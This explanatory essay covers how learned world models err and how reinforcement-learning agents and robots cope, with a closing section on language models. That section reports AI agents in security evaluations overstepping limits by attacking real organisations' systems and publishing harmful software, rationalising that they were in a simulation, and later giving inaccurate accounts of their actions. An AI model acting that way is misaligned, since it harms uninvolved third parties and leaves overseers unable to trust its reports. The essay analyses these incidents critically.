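Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic. The old proof allows the model to misplace another δ of the probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 the model would be completely wrong after 100 steps. But a prediction that has already gone wrong can't go wrong a second time. At least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the probability is still in the right place after 100 steps. Their limit is

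δ h (h − 1) / (1 + δ (h − 1))

The table compares the two for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original limit | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No better limit is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever, but in the model it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. With a horizon of 100, the machine's value is 100 in reality and about 50 in the model.

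An agent that adopts the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the limit. The model may undervalue the actual best policy by as much as the limit and overvalue another by the same amount, and the agent then picks the overvalued one.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in terms of such ranking mistakes. A model is exploitable if some policy A is better than some policy B in reality but worse in the model. In Doom, A could be a policy that dodges fireballs and B one that tries to make them disappear.

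A model can be wrong without being exploitable. In one of the paper's examples, the model replaces 30 per cent of every prediction with a jump to a random state, and it still ranks all the policies in the example correctly. But the paper proves that, for a rich enough set of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition. So does the set of policies that come within any fixed distance of the best possible value, which means that considering only good policies doesn't prevent the model from ranking some of them in the wrong order.

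To see why, we can picture the possible policies as points on a map. At each point, there is one direction in which value rises fastest in reality and one in which it rises fastest in the model. If that direction is north in reality and north-east in the model, a small step to the west-north-west improves the policy in reality and makes it worse in the model. The policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. Reversed pairs are absent only if the two directions agree throughout the region, and the paper proves that all policies would then rank in the same order in reality and in the model.

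The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will find it or that the difference in value is large enough to matter. Still, a stronger search probably has a better chance of finding a serious error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) points to a similar problem with learned reward models, where the gap between predicted and true reward grows as the agent optimises harder.

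### The safe horizon

To rule out large reversals, the paper considers only those in which reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For this to happen, the model must misjudge the value of at least one of the two policies by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's limit excludes that as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

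The paper calls this the safe horizon. If ε = 1, the largest reward the agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the horizon only about nine times longer. A stricter tolerance of ε = 0.1 shortens the horizon to less than four steps for δ = 0.01.

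These figures are hard to achieve because δ is the model's worst error in any state. If the model makes a fireball disappear in a situation where the real game never would, δ is about 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, so it applies to Doom only by analogy. Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain.

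*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a less pessimistic calculation for agents that must keep some cost below a limit. It shows that the gap between the imagined and the real cost depends on the model's average errors in the states that the real system visits. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and errors in states the system never visits have no effect. But the agent's new policy determines which states it visits, so designers can't measure these errors properly with old data alone.

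### Ensembles and short rollouts

One common remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that each learn from a different random sample of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little, so a large difference suggests that the predictions are unreliable. This method depends on the networks making different mistakes. If none of their samples includes a certain movement near a fireball, they might all predict the same wrong result.

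In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which combines an ensemble of networks with short rollouts, or runs of a few simulated steps. Each rollout starts from a state that the agent has visited in the real environment. MBPO picks one of the networks at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on the mistakes of any one network. An estimate of future reward replaces the steps after the rollout ends. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and retraining the model.

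On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a leading model-free method, did after 3 million. MBPO uses SAC to train its policy, but makes many more updates per real step. When SAC made a similar number of updates without a model, it learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of the gain came from the model.

Janner and colleagues also varied the length of the rollouts on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule increased them from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single steps gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The researchers' first theoretical guarantee was strongest for rollouts of zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well their models predicted the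 results of new policies.

On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model closely matched its real returns. Across the tasks, the models tended to underestimate real returns, whereas the low-temperature Doom models overestimated them tenfold. The close match and the underestimates are good evidence that the policies trained on these tasks had not profited much from errors in the models. This evidence doesn't rule out that a worse policy could score higher than a better one in a model, because checking that requires comparing two policies.

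Lambert and colleagues object that short rollouts give up much of a model's purpose, which is to anticipate the future. To look further ahead, MBPO relies on its estimate of future reward, which can also be wrong. Later researchers tried to make the rollouts more accurate or to use longer ones where that seemed safe. *Live in the Moment* (2022) trains the model to suit the agent's current policy and reports smaller errors than MBPO's over both single and multiple steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts each rollout's length according to where the model seems reliable.

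### Penalties for uncertain predictions

MBPO can test its policies in the real environment, but some agents have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. This is called offline reinforcement learning, and it is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Since the agent can't correct its model by acting, designers try to keep it away from situations where the model may be wrong.

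*MOPO* (2020) reduces the reward for uncertain predictions. If r is the predicted reward and u is a measure of uncertainty, the agent learns from

r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if r = 1 and λ = 2, an uncertainty of 0.6 turns the reward into a loss of 0.2. *MOReL* (2020) sets a sharp boundary instead. It divides combinations of states and actions into known and unknown ones, based on how much an ensemble disagrees about them. An imagined game ends with a large penalty as soon as the agent does something unknown.

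Instead of a penalty, Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried lately. This makes sense when the agent can test those actions in the real environment. In offline learning, the same bonus would draw the agent towards the model's worst errors. A penalty protects the agent from those errors but doesn't correct them.

*MOPO* proves that the agent will do about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. The guarantee is useful only if the recordings cover good behaviour. It also assumes that u never understates the model's true error. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains, MOPO in practice estimates u from an ensemble by a rule of thumb, so an error that all the networks share may escape the penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods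 assume the reward function is known. In Doom, by contrast, the agent's imagined score depended on the model's predictions of when the agent would die.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a more fundamental objection. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true rules of each simulated environment, methods that penalise uncertainty failed completely on most of the environments. These methods should have worked at their best, because there were no model errors left to exploit.

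The paper attributes this to the short rollouts. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps. The agent judges its fifth action partly by the estimated value of the state that action leads to. If rollouts reach that state only at their last step, the agent never takes an action from there, so it never corrects the estimate. When the estimate is too high, the agent learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. Some failures that researchers had blamed on the model may therefore come from the intended remedy, shortening the rollouts. An offline agent can't discover such a mistake by visiting the state in the real environment, as an agent like MBPO can.

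### Current agents that learn in imagination

The best-known agents that now learn this way belong to the Dreamer series. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the network that compressed the images separately from the one that predicted them, but the Dreamer agents train the two together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a model from real experience and then improves its policy and value estimates on imagined sequences of states and rewards.

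Agents of this type typically imagine only 15 to 20 steps at a time, which limits compounding error much as MBPO does. They can also keep collecting real experience with their latest policy, which exposes errors that the policy relies on. But the model can still be inaccurate. *STORI* found that DreamerV3 greatly underestimated how random a game was, and the low-temperature Doom controllers failed because their model had too little randomness.

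Dreamer 4 goes back to relying mainly on recorded video and actions to train its video model, and then trains a Minecraft agent inside that model, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). The same survey says that a fixed model fails most often in states that the agent reaches only after its policy changes. It describes a newer system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model. *Physical AI* also warns that the model's accuracy and the coverage of its data still limit what agents can learn inside a learned model.

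A good score in the real game shows that a policy has transferred, but not how accurately the model predicted that score. To measure that, researchers have to run the same policy in the model and the real game and compare the scores. *Physical AI* says that evaluating these agents still requires real experience or recordings kept out of training.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (October 2026) suggests that short rollouts are not always necessary. It trained an agent for a battle game with ten heroes entirely on imagined games of 1,400 time steps. When the agent played one of the two sides in the real game, it won 70.2 per cent of its matches against an agent supplied with the game's software. The paper used a loop like Dyna's to train the model, and estimates that this added 9.2 percentage points to the win rate in the real game, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 14.7 points.

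For an effective horizon of 1,400 steps and ε = 1, the safe-horizon formula requires a model error of no more than about one in two million in every state. The agent's success is consistent with the formula, which describes the worst case. An agent can also win a match even if its model gets many details wrong, as long as the strategies that win in the model mostly win in the real game too.

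## Robots that use learned world models on real hardware

A robot that learns while it moves can keep correcting its model, unlike an agent that trains only on recordings. But each mistake can damage the robot, and it can't practise faster than real time. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran a Dreamer agent on four robots, without a simulator, to test whether it could learn quickly enough to be practical.

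### Learning to walk in an hour

One of the robots was the A1, which has four legs and 12 motors. Its training repeated these steps:

1. The policy chose target angles for the motors 20 times a second, and the robot stored the results in a replay memory.
2. The world model trained on samples from this memory, learning to predict a compressed form of the next sensor readings and the reward.
3. The policy trained on imagined runs of 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of walking, with an estimate of the reward after that.

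The training ran in parallel with the walking, so the robot never had to stop and wait for it.

The robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later, and was walking after about an hour. SAC, the model-free method, learned only to roll over. The researchers then repeatedly knocked the walking robot down with a pole, and within ten more minutes it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones.

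The improvement probably came from learning, because the robot sensed its position equally often throughout. But the result comes from one training run, and Wu and colleagues did not push a copy of the robot with learning switched off, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training or whether a more accurate model caused it.

A robot arm that moved a soft object between two bins had a similar problem with light. It had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed at sunrise, when bright sunlight covered the scene. It recovered in about five hours, which was faster than learning from scratch. The light may also have become easier to deal with during those hours, so a comparison with a copy that had stopped learning would have been useful here too.

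### Inferring the ground from the last half-second

Ten minutes of practice is no help to a robot that has just stepped on oil. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, did all the training in simulation and made the A1 adapt in less than a second. Their method works as follows:

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers about the robot's situation, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into eight numbers, and a policy learns to walk using these and the robot's current state.
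2. A real robot doesn't have the 17 numbers, so another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight from the last half-second of commands and movements. A heavy load, for example, changes how far a joint moves in response to a command.
3. On the real robot, neither network learns any more. The policy sets the joint targets 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second.

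The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on the steps of a hiking trail, and in 90 per cent of runs across an oily sheet while wearing plastic on its feet. It carried up to 12 kilograms, about its own weight, although it had trained with at most 6.

Kumar and colleagues also switched the adaptation module off. With loads above 8 kilograms, the robot then rarely fell but stopped moving forward. The policy still received the robot's current state 100 times a second, so frequent observation was not enough to keep the robot moving forward without the module's estimate.

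This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the policy had learned to rely on the eight numbers. The simulated tests included a fairer comparison, with a policy trained without them.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy trained without the eight numbers | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
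| RMA with the module switched off | 52.1% |

RMA's advantage falls from 21 percentage points to 11 against the fairer baseline. The researchers did not test that baseline on the real robot, because they limited the number of comparisons to avoid damaging the hardware.

The table also shows that estimating the physical facts worked less well than estimating the eight numbers. The policy doesn't need to distinguish two situations that require the same movements, much as a value-equivalent model can ignore details that don't affect a plan's value. The adaptation module repairs the settings of the control loop, using what it learned in simulation. It isn't a world model, because it doesn't predict the results of actions.

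### Training one policy for many simulations

The policy without the eight numbers is an example of domain randomisation. Designers vary friction, weight and other properties of the simulated world during training, so that one policy learns to cope with the whole range, which they hope includes real conditions. Nothing needs to be estimated or repaired in use, but the policy may be more cautious than any one situation requires.

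*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of handling such a range. Both calculate the value of an action's outcome in several versions of the simulator. Average-case training uses the mean of these values, and worst-case training uses the lowest. Suppose one action leads to values of 10, 10 and 1 in three versions, and another leads to 6 in all of them. The first action scores higher in average-case training (7 against 6), and the second scores higher in worst-case training (6 against 1).

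The researchers used three versions of each of nine simulated tasks, such as balancing poles of different lengths, and tested each policy on versions it had not trained on. Worst-case training beat ordinary training on all nine tasks. Average-case training beat ordinary training on eight, but did not outperform worst-case training. The researchers also tried domain randomisation on two of the tasks, where it did worse than both worst-case and average-case training.

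The tests gave the worst-case agent an advantage, however, because the ordinary agent trained on the mildest version of each task. The ordinary agent did better when the researchers moved its training closer to the test conditions. The worst-case agent's performance also depended on which versions it trained on. On a task with a swinging pendulum, it improved as the longest training pendulum approached the test lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Worst-case training therefore protects against the worst version the designers thought of, which may be milder than what the robot encounters. All of these tests were in simulation.

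### An arm that plans with a video model

Unlike the robots described so far, the arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses a world model to search for its next action. One network in the model learned from a large collection of videos to represent images as lists of numbers, called features. A second network then learned to predict the features of the next image from the current ones and the arm's movement. It was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common research robot.

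The researchers give the arm a photograph of the goal. The planner tries 800 movements in the model and keeps those whose predicted features are closest to the photograph's. It repeats this ten times, each time sampling near the best movements so far. The arm makes the chosen movement, takes a new image and plans again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds. A movement can cover at most about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data.

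The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared the results with those of Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded movements. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
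| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The model was not very accurate, at least for reaching. In one test it rated a movement of about 5 centimetres as best, when the correct movement was 10 centimetres. Frequent observation can make up for such an error, as in the earlier example of a robot that moved only half as far as its model predicted. In the reaching tests the arm got closer with every movement and ended within 4 centimetres of its goal.

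Feedback helps less with grasping, where a small error at the wrong moment makes the fingers miss the rim of the cup. A comparison with another world model also suggests that frequent observation is not enough. In one of the laboratories, the arm was also tested with Cosmos, a model that generates video, in place of V-JEPA 2. It still replanned after every movement but never managed to pick up and place the cup, whereas with V-JEPA 2 it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The difference may not be due only to the models' accuracy, because Cosmos was so slow that the planner tried only 80 candidate movements at a time, and planning each movement still took four minutes.

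All these hardware results come from closed-loop runs, with no comparison to an arm following a plan made in advance. The model stayed fixed, so updating it can't explain the arm's success. The researchers also did part of the planning for picking up and placing an object by supplying photographs of two intermediate goals, so the model didn't have to predict the whole task.

### When the camera moves

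V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm. This is difficult when the robot's base is out of view, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

If each movement is as long as the remaining gap, simple geometry shows that feedback can correct this kind of error only when the model's directions are wrong by less than 60 degrees. With an error of 30 degrees, the arm misses, but each movement shrinks the gap to 2 sin(15°), or 52 per cent, of its previous length. After four movements it is down to 7 per cent. With an error of 60 degrees, the gap stays the same length and the arm circles the target. With a larger error, the arm moves away. As with the reversed handle, looking more often doesn't help if the corrections go the wrong way.

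### How often a robot needs to replan

Replanning after every step takes a lot of computation. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this replanning a real Franka arm could skip. The arm pushed a door open or moved a T-shaped block. Motion-capture cameras tracked a few points on the object and the arm, so a small learned model could predict where these points would go without having to interpret images.

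The arm keeps to its old plan until the distance d between the actual and predicted positions exceeds a tolerance:

tolerance = ε₀ × exp(−a d̄) × exp(−b S̄)

S measures how much the positions change for a command of a given size. Bars mark averages over recent steps, and ε₀, a and b are constants. Near a door's hinge, a small push turns the door a long way, so S is large and the arm replans sooner. With b = 1, a rise in S̄ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the tolerance by more than three-quarters.

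The table compares this rule with replanning at every step, over ten trials per task and method. The last two columns give the average number of predictions the planner requested from the model per trial.

| Task | Successes, every step | Successes, AdaReP | Predictions, every step | Predictions, AdaReP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door to 90° | 9 | 9 | 159,000 | 14,000 |
| Open door to 180° | 6 | 7 | 198,000 | 24,000 |
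| Slide block | 8 | 8 | 345,000 | 60,000 |
| Rotate block | 6 | 7 | 407,000 | 64,000 |
| Slide and rotate block | 5 | 5 | 834,000 | 115,000 |

AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials and replanning at every step succeeded in 34, a difference that could easily be chance. Both methods used the same fixed model, so the comparison shows that most of the replanning on the arm was unnecessary. AdaReP still checked the positions at every step, so the comparison doesn't show that the arm could work without observation. Cheng and colleagues did not test an open-loop plan or replanning at fixed intervals on the arm.

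They did try fixed intervals in simulation, where some tasks tolerated long intervals and performance on others quickly got worse. Their theory suggests a reason, because its upper limit on the extra cost contains the factor m A², where m is the number of steps between plans and A is the largest factor by which a deviation can be multiplied within that time. Replanning every five steps instead of every step raises m A² from 1.4 to 31 if deviations grow by 20 per cent per step, but only from 0.64 to 3.2 if they shrink by 20 per cent per step.

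A simulated experiment isolates the effect of replanning more cleanly. In *VLCP* (2026), a language model wrote code to control a simulated robot that was given the exact positions of objects. When the model rewrote the code every 50 steps, the robot completed 35.1 per cent of its tasks. When it wrote only one program for the whole attempt, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The system had no learned world model, so the result does not show how well replanning makes up for errors in one.

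Replanning may add less if the original plan already allows for change. The robot in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) grasped moving objects by predicting where they would be. Revising the last part of the plan from new observations raised success from 80 to 83.3 per cent over 300 trials, a difference that may be due to chance. Making the robot wait for its full plan before moving cut success to 50.3 per cent. When objects are moving, waiting for a plan can therefore lower success more than following an out-of-date one.

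Some systems replan after particular events instead of at fixed intervals. *RoboFlow4D* (2026) makes a new plan after each part of a task, and *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a real robot arm that replans when it loses contact with the block it is pushing.

### How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong movement

*Towards Safe World Models* follows errors through six stages: observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In its example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the obstacle drops out of the robot's memory, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in carrying out the plan may then leave too little time to stop.

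A new observation can stop this sequence if it shows the obstacle in time. The sequence is harder to stop in a robot like the walking A1, because its policy learned from imagined experience and has to train again before a corrected model can change how the robot moves.

The survey gives an example defence for each stage, such as MOPO's penalty for uncertain predictions or a shield that blocks unsafe actions. None of the hardware experiments above tested either of these. The two defences that were tested by direct comparison on a robot are RMA's adaptation module, which improved success, and AdaReP's replanning rule, which mainly saved computation.

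Replanning can also introduce errors. *MoMa-NMP* (2026) tested a neural network that plans movements for a robot arm on a mobile base, using a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. On the real robot, replanning from new observations led to more collisions. The software deleted map points close to the robot so that it would not treat its own body as an obstacle, but this sometimes deleted real obstacles too.

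## Language models with a wrong picture of their surroundings

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or symbol in a sequence. A robot can check its model of the world against camera images, but a language model usually has only text. It may learn an inaccurate map of the world from that text, or have an accurate map but lose track of its position on it. Its instructions may also contain false information, as they did in security tests during which several of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations.

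### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network of this type could learn the streets of Manhattan from directions alone. They wrote each taxi ride as a line of text giving its start, its destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths calculated after slightly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

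During a ride, the network never receives its position. It has to work that out from its starting point and the moves so far, so one mistake can put all its later moves in the wrong place.

Nearly every move the three networks predicted was legal, so all three passed the usual test. When they planned whole routes between new pairs of places, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes were valid. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

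Vafa and colleagues therefore used a test they call sequence compression, which compares pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same moves are possible after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. A move counts as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. A pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both routes, and 0 otherwise. Another test, sequence distinction, uses routes that end in different places and measures how many of the real differences in legal continuations the network gets right.

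They also forced the networks off their routes. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move or the legal move it rated least likely. The replacement appeared in the network's text, and a valid route to the destination always remained.

| Test | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (same place) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
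| Distinction (different places) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| With 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| With 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| With 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| With 75% least likely moves | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest-path network seems to have failed after almost any detour. Its training routes averaged just under 40 moves, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about a third of rides would include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. The network's training data contained only shortest paths, so a detour took it outside that data. The random walks covered many more of the ways a car can move. The network trained on them was larger than the shortest-path network, but size can't explain its success, because the network trained on altered shortest paths was just as large.

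Finally, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just random mistakes and that it was very far from having recovered the street map.

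Large language models that solved seating puzzles with three people showed similar gaps. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but scored only 0.21 for compression because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues.

### A good map and a lost position

The taxi network's problems came partly from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. After this training, 85 per cent of an ordinary network's routes were valid with 75 per cent random detours, and its compression score was 0.65.

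They also trained a network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the move taken, which is close to what a world model does. This raised the detour score to 95 per cent and the compression score to 0.71, and the remaining errors in the reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. But a network trained by another method scored 87 per cent with detours despite a compression score of only 0.32, so a low compression score does not reliably predict that a network will handle detours badly.

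In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the original random-walk network and concluded that its map had been good all along. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they checked, they could tell from this activity when the car was there, at least 90 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers placed the car one move from its destination, then replaced the internal code for its intersection with the code for another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. Inserting the code for a random intersection produced that move only 8 per cent of the time. The network had also learned the streets. The researchers could identify the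 next intersection from the network's internal state and a legal move 89 per cent of the time, even for intersections they had left out when fitting their method.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of its position. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap, so each one slightly activates others. Normally the signal for the true intersection is the strongest, but it weakens when the car has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Repeated detours create this situation, which hardly ever occurred in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then dominate and lead the network to make a move that is legal there but not where the car is. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with similar codes tend to allow the same moves, and the network can recover its position from the intersections it passed earlier.

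The researchers confirmed this by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move, which in effect told the network where it was without changing its map. The share of ordinary test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the correction was too crude or errors about position are not the only problem.

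Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place from the compression test. The network had the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

The test is also very strict. Suppose the test uses 30 continuations of 20 moves for each pair, and the network has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake on each move. A pair would pass only 55 per cent of the time, since 0.999⁶⁰⁰ is 0.55. A network with a nearly perfect map could therefore score near 0.5.

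This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections inside these networks, so the original conclusion that their maps are poor still seems right. The two kinds of network need different repairs. Regular information about its position would help the random-walk network, but a network without a proper map would still lack information about which moves were legal from that position.

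### Wrong predictions that did not affect success

Language agents, which use a language model to choose actions, often receive regular information about the state of the world. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied what happens when such an agent wrongly predicts the results of its actions. Their tasks consisted of linked steps, such as a workflow in which some jobs must wait for others. The agent chose an action and predicted which steps would change status, for example from "pending" to "completed". They counted a wrongly predicted status as a hallucinated state.

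Hybrid planning adds a small separate world model trained on the actual results of actions. The agent sees this model's predictions before it chooses an action. The system then measures agreement by dividing the number of changes that both the agent and the small model predict by the number that at least one of them predicts. If the agent predicts that an action will complete steps 3 and 7 and the small model predicts that it will complete only step 3, the agreement is 1/2. When agreement is too low, the system shows the agent the discrepancy and prompts it to revise its prediction or its action.

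In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the method cut hallucinated states from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent but used about 20 per cent more text. The model completed every task with or without the method.

The likely reason is that each time the agent had to choose an action, it received the true state of every step and a list of possible actions. If it wrongly expected an action to complete a step, its next prompt showed that the step was still pending. Errors therefore could not build up as they do when a model runs on its own output. A test on a different task, following links between facts, is consistent with this explanation. Without the method, 88.8 per cent of the predicted states were wrong, but the agent still succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time. With it, 79.7 per cent were wrong and the agent succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time.

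These results suggest that feedback can compensate for much model error, but they don't prove it. Song and Cai did not test a comparison agent without access to the true state, so the tasks may have been easy. The overall figures also include only completed episodes, and another table gives live success rates of 75.5 and 79.5 per cent for the same language model on one of the four benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with 100 per cent. The paper's main comparison, in which success rises from 66.8 to 83.8 per cent, uses a simulated agent that the researchers calibrated on only five live episodes. Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini and may make fewer wrong predictions.

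### Real systems taken for part of a test

An agent can also have accurate information about each result and still be wrong about where it is acting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected to the real internet.

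The three models described their surroundings differently and also responded differently to contrary evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it assumed the system was part of the exercise and carried on. It was wrong to think it had permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

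An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later worked out that one of the systems it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped. This is the clearest case of evidence correcting a false belief. But when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack, so the correction was partly luck.

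Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early on, it wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim as too strong in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, because the claim had relied on what the models said about themselves. Later tests gave good reason to doubt that Mythos 5 had acted on a mistaken belief. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence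 was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw single results from the run without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

The September assessment also added an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit. When it couldn't, it attacked a machine belonging to an outside organisation. When asked about this afterwards, it said in 79 per cent of its answers that the machine had been built for the exercise, and in the rest that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. These answers have the same weakness as the models' other statements about themselves, and Anthropic has studied this incident less closely.

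### Misreading the evidence and ignoring the risk

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies its actions, and to recklessness, in which it pursues its task even though this could cause harm. A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose an agent is told it has no internet access but still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is on the real internet. It then sees three independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its estimate should rise to 9 per cent after the first sign, 50 per cent after the second and 91 per cent after the third.

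An agent with biased reasoning explains away each sign that its target is real, and its estimate of the chance that it is attacking a stranger stays near 1 per cent. A reckless agent may correctly raise its estimate to 9 per cent and still continue, although a risk that high is a good reason to stop. The false instructions can excuse an agent's low starting estimate. Some realistic details are also weak evidence, because designers of security exercises often include them on purpose. Neither point excuses a model that recognises the possible harm and goes ahead.

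When the taxi network loses track of its position, it makes an illegal move that anyone checking the route can see. The agents in the security tests, by contrast, used feedback well. They observed what happened, got round obstacles and broke into the systems they had chosen. But a successful break-in looks like progress whether the system belongs to the exercise or to a stranger, so it can't correct an agent's false belief about where it is. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work in either case. To find the error, an agent would have to check something that differs between the two cases, such as who owns the system, and be prepared to stop if it belongs to a stranger.

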